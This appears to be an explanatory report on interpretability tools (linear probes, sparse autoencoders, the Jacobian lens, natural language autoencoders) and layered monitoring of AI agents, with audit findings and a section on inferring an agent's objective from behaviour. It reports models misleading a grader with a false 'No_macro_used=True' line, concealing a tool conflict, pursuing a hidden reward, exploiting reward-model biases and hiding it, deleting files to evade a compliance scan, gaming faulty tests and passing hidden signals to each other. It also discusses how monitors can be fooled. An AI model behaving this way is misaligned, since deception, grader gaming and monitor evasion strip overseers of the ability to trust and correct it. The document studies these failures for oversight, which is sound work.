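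Nanda also points out that a search can show that a deceptive computation exists but can't prove that there is none, because it may have missed one. One suggested solution is to understand 99.9% of the model and run only that part, which would leave out any deceptive computation in the rest. In the debate that followed, one participant replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covers. The remaining 0.1% would also be large, amounting to a billion weights in a model with a trillion.

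Another participant thought Nanda was asking for more than overseers need. In this view, overseers only need to learn whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling from one model to the next, without finding every deceptive computation. This is a much easier task, but it assumes that the tools miss about the same share of deception in each model. If newer models hid their deception better, the tools could detect less of it even as it became more common.

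Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several imperfect defences that catch different failures. It can also improve the other defences, as when Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being evaluated to make behavioural tests more realistic. Nanda also considers reading a model's written reasoning a useful layer. One critic who agreed with most of Nanda's argument put less weight on written reasoning, because they expected the models most in need of control to reason in a form people can't read. The same critic doubted that internal evidence would convince other people that a model was deceptive. This matters because a developer who wants to halt a profitable model has to persuade colleagues who can't interpret activations themselves.

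### Pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues (December 2025), describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in full the algorithms a network has learned. The team now works directly on problems that affect whether the development of highly capable AI goes well, choosing those where its skills give it an advantage and measuring progress by experiment. The team concedes, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents over long chains of thought.

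Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to mainly try to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

A probe that catches reward hacking is useful even if nobody can explain exactly what it detects. But without an explanation, the only reason to trust it is its record on test cases, which may differ from the cases that matter. Monitors of inputs and outputs have the same weakness, so researchers can compare the two methods directly, using the same agents and the same limit on false alarms.

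### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI uses a layered system to monitor its own staff's use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) numbers the automated layers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, Layer 1 is a reviewer model, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to step in before an incident escalates. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI had no promising backup for reading its models' reasoning and used no other white-box techniques. At least the second claim no longer holds, because Layer 0 uses probes.

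The order makes sense because each step takes more resources than the one before. A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the network already produces. A reviewer needs more because another language model has to process the whole session. An investigative agent needs still more because it works in repeated cycles and can use tools to look things up. Human review comes last because human attention is the scarcest resource.

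*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes two simpler systems, published by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that also begin with probes and then pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the network, and its system checks the user's input together with the model's reply for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and check only inputs, to detect cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

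Both of those systems look for harmful users, whereas OpenAI's system has to detect misbehavior by the agent itself, whose training could in principle have taught it to evade the probes.

How much protection layers give depends on how they are connected. Suppose three layers each catch 90% of harmful sessions, and their misses are unrelated. If each layer checks only the sessions the previous one flagged, all three have to catch a harmful session, so the system catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. This arrangement uses few resources and raises few false alarms, but it misses more harmful sessions than any single layer would. A company that uses it needs a very sensitive first layer, because later layers never check the sessions that the first one misses. If every layer checks every session and any of them can raise the alarm, the system misses a harmful session only when all three layers miss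 it. That happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in a thousand, but the false alarms of all three layers add up.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is also optimistic, because misses are usually related. Reasoning as persuasive as Mythos 5's might fool a reviewer and then an investigative agent that reads the same transcript. The best argument for including a probe, even one less accurate than the reviewer, is that it uses different evidence and so is less likely to fail on the same cases.

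OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people or models try to get past the monitors (red-teaming). Recorded incidents are realistic, but there are few of them, and a monitor revised after an incident should be expected to catch it. Audits can estimate how much the monitors miss in daily use, but only roughly. If auditors checked 3,000 random sessions that raised no alarm and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 100 a day at 100,000 sessions a day.

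OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists monitoring as only one of several defences, alongside alignment training, sandboxing and safeguards that block harmful requests. For wide public release, the Astra system card names the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and says there is "no substitute" for it.

A developer could respond to alarms by training the model to stop doing whatever sets them off, but the model might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better, and the number of alarms would fall either way. OpenAI says it wants to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. A developer could check for evasion by keeping some monitors entirely out of training and seeing whether their alarms fall too.

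## How internal computations are read

The probes in OpenAI's Layer 0 are the simplest of several tools that turn activations into something people can use. Other tools split an activation into labelled parts, list the words it pushes the model towards, or describe it in sentences. All of them give evidence about what information an activation contains, but finding out whether the model uses that information requires steering.

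### Linear probes

A linear probe takes one activation, the list of numbers h for a token at some layer, and computes a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant that puts the cut-off at zero. Researchers choose w and b using examples with known labels.

One way to choose w is to take the average of the activations that have the property and subtract the average of those that don't, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Suppose a coding agent's activations had only two numbers. In two runs where it cheated on its tests, they were (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). In two honest runs, they were (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference is w = (3, 1). Halfway between the averages, at (3.5, 1.5), w·h is 12, so setting b to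 −12 puts the cut-off there. A new activation of (5, 1) scores 15 + 1 − 12 = 4, on the cheating side, and (2, 3) scores 6 + 3 − 12 = −3, on the honest side.

Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. It converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 4 would become about 98%. Real probes do the same arithmetic with thousands of numbers.

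The examples can come from simple prompts instead of an agent's behaviour. To get a direction for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

If a probe works on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations can separate the two groups, but it may do so using a property other than the intended one.

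### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its makers trained it on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one matches a recognisable concept. Activations are hard to read because concepts overlap in them, and such features would separate those concepts.

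The SAE first computes a strength for every feature, z = φ(Eh + e), where E and e are learned weights and the function φ sets most strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + d, where the columns of D are the feature directions and d is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets the weight of this sum. Suppose the activation is (3, 3) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could rebuild the activation from (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strength 3 each, a total of 6, or from the diagonal alone at strength 4.24. Using the diagonal gives a smaller penalty, so a combination that occurs often tends to get its own feature.

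The output is a short list of active features and their strengths. Someone still has to name the features, usually by having a language model summarise the passages that activate each one most strongly.

*Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at the bank Barclays, applies SAEs to an agent's decision to use a tool. The researchers used recorded agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset in which each step has a reference answer for whether it needs a tool. They fed the history before each step into two open-weight models, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, and converted them into SAE features. They trained a linear probe to predict the reference answer from these features and, for comparison, another probe to predict it directly from the activations.

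| Accuracy at predicting whether a step needs a tool | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |

About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The raw activations did better because an SAE loses some information when it converts them into features. The researchers still prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them. Of the five features that mattered most for GPT-OSS, four respond to numbers, measurements or mathematics. An auditor could see from these features, but not from the raw probe, that the probe may partly be detecting numerical subject matter, which in this dataset often comes with a need for a tool.

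The researchers also had GPT-OSS choose its own actions in 760 recorded episodes. It skipped the tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 258 of these 343 omissions, or 75%, almost the same as the 74% it catches among all steps that need a tool. The probe therefore seems to detect whether the situation calls for a tool. If it were detecting the model's intention to call one, it should do much worse when the model is about to skip the call. This makes the probe useful for catching omissions, although it also flags 23% of the steps that don't need a tool.

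Another probe in the study rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high. It was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS, but always answering "low" would have been nearly as accurate because 88.8% of the calls were low-risk. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, which is a better measure of its performance.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is Gurnee and colleagues' technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. It takes an activation from any layer and returns a ranked list of tokens, mostly words.

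To choose a token, a network multiplies the last layer's list of numbers by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older technique, the logit lens, applies U directly to an earlier layer's list. This works only if the earlier layer represents concepts in the same way as the last one. For example, if a middle layer represents "basketball" by a high second number, as in (0, 5), but the last layer represents it by a high first number, the logit lens would miss it.

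The Jacobian lens translates the activation into the last layer's terms before applying U. Suppose researchers change an activation h by a small amount δ. The last layer's list f, at the same position in the text or a later one, then changes by approximately

(∂f/∂h) δ

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in f changes per unit change in each number in h. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 prompts and averaged it over the prompts and over the positions of h and f, which gave one table J for each layer. In the basketball example, J would exchange the two numbers and turn (0, 5) into (5, 0). The readout is

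softmax(U · norm(J h))

where norm is the rescaling that the network itself applies before U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula for the change holds only when δ is small, but the lens applies J to the whole activation, so the readout is approximate.

A word ranks high when, averaged over many contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to say it now or later. In any one context, the model may use the same information for something else and never say the word. For example, when a prompt asks for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", "spider" appears in the readout, although it isn't in the prompt or the answer. Averaging keeps the effect on saying the word, which many contexts share, and tends to cancel out uses specific to one context. The readout therefore lists words the model is disposed to say, rather than predicting its next word.

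*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, explains why later positions matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it immediately looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before it is clear which ones it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word but quite likely to come up later. Most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting those later words. The reviewer also explains that averaged Jacobians work better than a table trained to predict the last layer's list from an earlier one, because such a table learns what usually follows from a concept and so tends to skip ahead to the model's conclusion.

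The lens can reveal the steps of a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered correctly without writing out any steps. The intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers, followed by the answer, 49.

Reading internal computations can also suggest explanations for odd behaviour. In an audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. While it was reading the results, the readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. This case impressed the reviewer because that explanation had not been obvious from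 the transcript.

The lens produces a list of words, so a reader may see "fake" without learning what is fake. Because the lens has one direction for each token, a concept such as "prompt injection" appears only as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a readout for longer phrases. The lens also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readouts from later layers are unintelligible.

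The reviewer's team reproduced many of the results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them. One reader of the review tested whether the lens could detect models that follow a hint without saying so. It had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the minimum the reader had set in advance as meaningful.

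### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and predicts the original activation.

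The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A linear step then turns its final state into ĥ, an estimate of the activation.

Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error between the true activation h and the reconstructor's estimate ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to shrink this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that led to small errors more likely. Each depends on the other, because a good explanation is rewarded only if the reconstructor can estimate the activation from it accurately.

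If both models start as plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stopped. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the explanations.

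Reconstruction is scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so the text leaves out a large part of each activation.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate several puzzles, including why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. One replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". This made them suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They then found such examples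 in the training data, which is strong independent support for their interpretation.

In another case, testers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The researchers checked the first part of this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and confirmed that the model's own answer had outweighed the tool's.

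In a similar case, the Jacobian lens gave a more alarming reading, the word "hiding", before the wrong result had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. Someone who saw only that word could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a plan to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any explanation referred to a test. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

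Checking 50 tokens per transcript gives 50 chances of a false alarm, so if the explanations wrongly mentioned a test once in a thousand tokens, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware of being tested. Changes in the rate are therefore more informative than the rate itself. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and it fell or stayed level when they rewrote test questions to resemble real requests.

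The tool also missed cases. On one test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

In Anthropic's audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a coding task. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the explanations, the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader, but its output contained none of this reasoning. The false label was visible in the code, so a careful outside reader could have caught it without knowing the motive.

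### An auditing benchmark

To test whether NLAs help an investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

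Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's explanations linked the habit to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

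NLAs did not always help. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the invented study, they usually found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, because the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

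With the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in a model's readouts on ordinary prompts, including ones as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?". Researchers had used a large amount of text to train a single unusual idea into the model, and the idea was active even on unrelated questions, which made it easier to detect. An objective that a model picked up gradually in normal training might be harder to find.

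### Good reconstructions from false explanations

The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

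Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model is "thinking". Rules of thumb that work for one kind of claim may not work for the other.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the training objective. For good reconstruction, an explanation must contain enough information to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer named the same king whenever a text was about Korean history. The reconstructor could learn to treat his name as a label for the topic and rebuild the activation well, even if the texts never mentioned him.

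*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev, who independently built a similar tool. The tool's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that reconstructing an activation from an explanation can depend on the explanation's wording even when its content is false.

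Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two models relied on a private code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it mostly doesn't depend on exact wording. This test can't establish that the explanations are true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is also false. In another test, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

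Another test is to hide something known in a model and see whether the tool recovers it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) did this with models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA recovered the word for most of the models. They also found that an NLA can still work after the model it was built for is lightly trained further, so developers would not have to train a new NLA for every version.

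The compute that NLAs require limits their use in monitoring. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token run would require generating about five million tokens. A probe computes only one weighted sum per token.

### Information a model holds but doesn't use

Decoding a property from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose that in the two-number example, the rest of the network uses only the first number, and the second tends to rise and fall with it. A probe on the second number could be very accurate, but changing that number wouldn't affect the model's behaviour.

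Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language, and varied the task that followed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" parts of the activations.

| Task | Normal result | After exchanging "Spanish" and "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
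| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence in the passage | Found | Found |

Results were similar across eight passages. When the model had to name the language or reason about it, it used the representation that the lens reads. It did not use that representation when it simply wrote Spanish, so it must have used information about the language stored in some other form.

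Information can also guide a model without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the width, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

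So a coding agent may be cheating even if the readout contains no sign of it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour might become automatic in this way if a model has practised it enough, and bypass the representations that the lens reads.

### Testing for use

The simplest test is steering, which replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. A swap is more precise because it exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation were (3, 1, 5), where the first number is the amount of "spider" and the second is the amount of "ant", the swap would give (1, 3, 5). Real concept directions overlap, so researchers first have to calculate how much of each the activation contains.

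In the question about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8", so the model may not have reasoned from "spider" to "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then its number of legs.

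The researchers also tested how much of a probe's direction affects the answer. They built difference-of-means probes for the unspoken concepts and split each one into a part made of lens directions, which accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping along the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens part later in the network, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of a probe's direction can therefore reflect information that has little effect on the answer.

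Like any steering, a swap needs a random change of the same size for comparison. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied a careful version of this control to agents that pass each other hidden signals. One agent had to decode a signal as "negative", "neutral" or "hot". With no intervention, it misread 2% of the negative signals as hot. Swapping its "negative" and "hot" directions raised this to 57%, but swapping the directions for random pairs of words at the same strength kept it at or below 2%. The researchers made no change at the position where the agent gives its answer, so the swap must have worked through what the agent had represented earlier.

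Random words are a stricter control than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the network amplifies the directions for words up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A random direction of the same size may have little effect just because the network amplifies it so weakly.

Even with a good control, steering may change what a model says without changing the reasoning behind it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises this objection to an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Removing directions for words such as "fake" may work partly by stopping the model from writing them, which would affect everything it writes afterwards.

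An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an NLA's explanation of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Steering the model along the difference between the two made odd numbers much more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed what the model represented about the reward and not just which words it favoured. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

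## Whether behaviour can reveal an agent's objective

When Opus 4.6 kept choosing even numbers, an outside tester could have discovered the reward's role by moving the reward to odd numbers and seeing whether the answers changed. Testers can often use behaviour to tell two objectives apart once they think of a situation where the objectives would lead to different actions. This is difficult when the objectives lead to the same actions in every situation anyone has tried.

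### Three coding agents and a faulty test

Agent A aims to write correct software, and agent B aims to pass the tests it is given. An overseer asks each for a function that returns the number of days in a month, with tests for January, February and April 2023. Both write the same correct function. Then someone adds a test that expects 28 days in February 2024, although 2024 was a leap year. Agent A leaves its function returning 29, fails the test and reports the test as faulty. Agent B changes its function to return 28.

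Agent C also aims to pass the tests, but it acts like agent A whenever it suspects that someone is evaluating it.

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests correct | Correct code | Correct code | Correct code |
| Faulty test in an obvious exercise | Reports the test | Returns 28 | Reports the test |
| Faulty test in an ordinary job | Reports the test | Returns 28 | Returns 28 |

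As long as the tests are correct, all three agents produce the same code. An overseer who began equally confident in each possibility should remain so after a million such runs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

Waiting for a faulty test to turn up is slow. If one task in 200 has one, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 61% chance of including none. It is better to write faulty tests on purpose, as Bobadilla and colleagues did in the EPISTEME experiment. The two models they tested cheated in only some runs, so they don't closely match either agent A, which would never cheat, or agent B, which always would. The models may have had competing tendencies, or an objective that depends on some unidentified detail of the task.

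### Objectives and mistakes

An overseer who could watch an agent in every possible situation, including ordinary jobs that the agent believes nobody will check, could tell agents A, B and C apart. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behaviour doesn't reveal what an agent wants unless the observer also assumes something about how well the agent plans. They were writing about machines that learn human preferences from behaviour, but the proof covers any agent that might make mistakes.

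In their set-up, the policy π is the agent's complete rule for what to do in each situation. The reward function R scores every action in every situation. The planner p, which contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases, turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation of the agent is a pair (p, R) for which

p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy π, which describes how it acts in every situation, and wants to infer its reward function R. Every possible R is consistent with π, because there is always a planner (a function from rewards to policies) that outputs π whatever R is.

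For example, suppose an agent writes code that returns 28 days for February 2024, matching an incorrect test. The agent might want to pass tests and be good at planning for that goal, or it might want correct software but mistakenly trust tests over its own knowledge. If it always makes that mistake, both explanations predict the same code in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that this favours absurd explanations. In one, the agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless. In another, the agent wants exactly what it does, so R is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest score. A third reverses this, so the agent dislikes everything it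 does and always picks the worst action available.

The absurd pairs are short because every explanation that fits the behaviour already contains the agent's policy, which is the result of applying p to R. A few more lines of program turn that policy into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. The paper argues for this last claim but doesn't prove it. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that makes the sensible explanation the shortest.

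Simplicity can't even rule out the opposite of the agent's true objective. If a planner p and a reward R fit the agent's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that pursues the reverse of any reward it receives. An agent that skilfully tries to write correct software behaves exactly like one that wants broken software but always does the opposite of what would achieve it, and the programs that describe the two agents are about equally long.

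An overseer who only wants to predict the agent's next action could ignore the difference between these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when the agent changes. If more training improves its planning, an agent that trusted tests too much will start to report the faulty tests, while an agent that wanted to pass tests will find better ways to pass them.

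Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that don't come from the observations. People do this whenever they judge what someone else wants, and they often agree because they make the same assumptions. Researchers commonly assume that agents are roughly rational, making small mistakes often and large ones rarely. This assumption rules out the agent that always acts against its own objective, but it fails when mistakes are systematic, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Researchers can then model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

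An overseer can also check whether a coding agent knows the relevant fact by asking it how many days February 2024 had. If the agent answers 29 but writes code that returns 28, ignorance is no longer a good explanation, although a model may fail to use during a task what it can say when asked. AISI's researchers ran much the same check on Mythos 5.

Inferring an agent's objective requires assumptions even when its algorithm is visible. A follow-up post, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes knowing an agent's algorithm from also knowing which parts of it are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. A reader compared the first case to having a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string. The structure is visible, but someone still has to decide which part to call "preferences", and several choices may fit. Requiring preferences to change much more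 slowly than beliefs would rule out some of those choices.

Another reader thought that preferences might be identifiable anyway, because treating them as a separate part makes an agent easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch ends, an observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal has to update only one fact. The reply was that this may well be true but needs testing. A similar test for a coding agent would be to look for an internal representation that, when changed, alters the agent's choices across many tasks as a new objective would.

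### What a clean test record establishes

Behavioural tests can put a limit on how often an agent fails in situations like the ones tested. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

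The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 3%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to set alarm thresholds, where a limit of 5% requires at least 59 independent cases.

An agent with a long clean record may still fail many times. An agent that runs 100,000 sessions a day would need 300,000 clean trials to bring the upper bound on its failures down to one a day. The trials also have to be independent, and 100 variations on five scenarios may provide little more evidence than the five scenarios alone.

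The bound applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the trials. Agent C would pass any number of trials that it recognised as exercises, and each pass would lower the bound on its failure rate in exercises. But it could still fail every ordinary job in which a test was wrong.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Anthropic looked for this kind of dependence before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking company techniques to students, a compliance scan is about to find the files, and a maintenance window would let it delete them without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it might be in a test.

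The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions they suspected were related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They computed the other four by contrasting prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

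Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also brought back misaligned actions, at a rate of up to 8–9%, though for most directions the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. In the scenario about the leaked files, the model deleted the files when steered, after refusing to do so without steering. The unsteered model hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that its behaviour was affected by an awareness of being tested that it didn't write down.

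As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never took a misaligned action, so the result wasn't simply due to disturbing the network. The control doesn't fully cover the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers didn't adjust those to the same size. The file deletions happened when they suppressed one of these four directions. They also chose the steering strengths by trial and error and left out runs with garbled output.

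The effect was smaller or absent on two other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Model wrote that it suspected a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The normal model never misbehaved in the 100 general scenarios, which by the 3/n rule puts its rate of misbehaviour in similar scenarios below 3%. The steered model exceeded that rate on the same prompts, so the bound depends on the model's internal state as well as on the scenarios. It therefore may not hold in real use, where the model may have no reason to suspect a test.

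Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The steered model still misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11% on the general scenarios and over 40% on research sabotage. Training therefore seems to have improved the model in other ways too. The same steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which did worse than Sonnet 4 with some directions.

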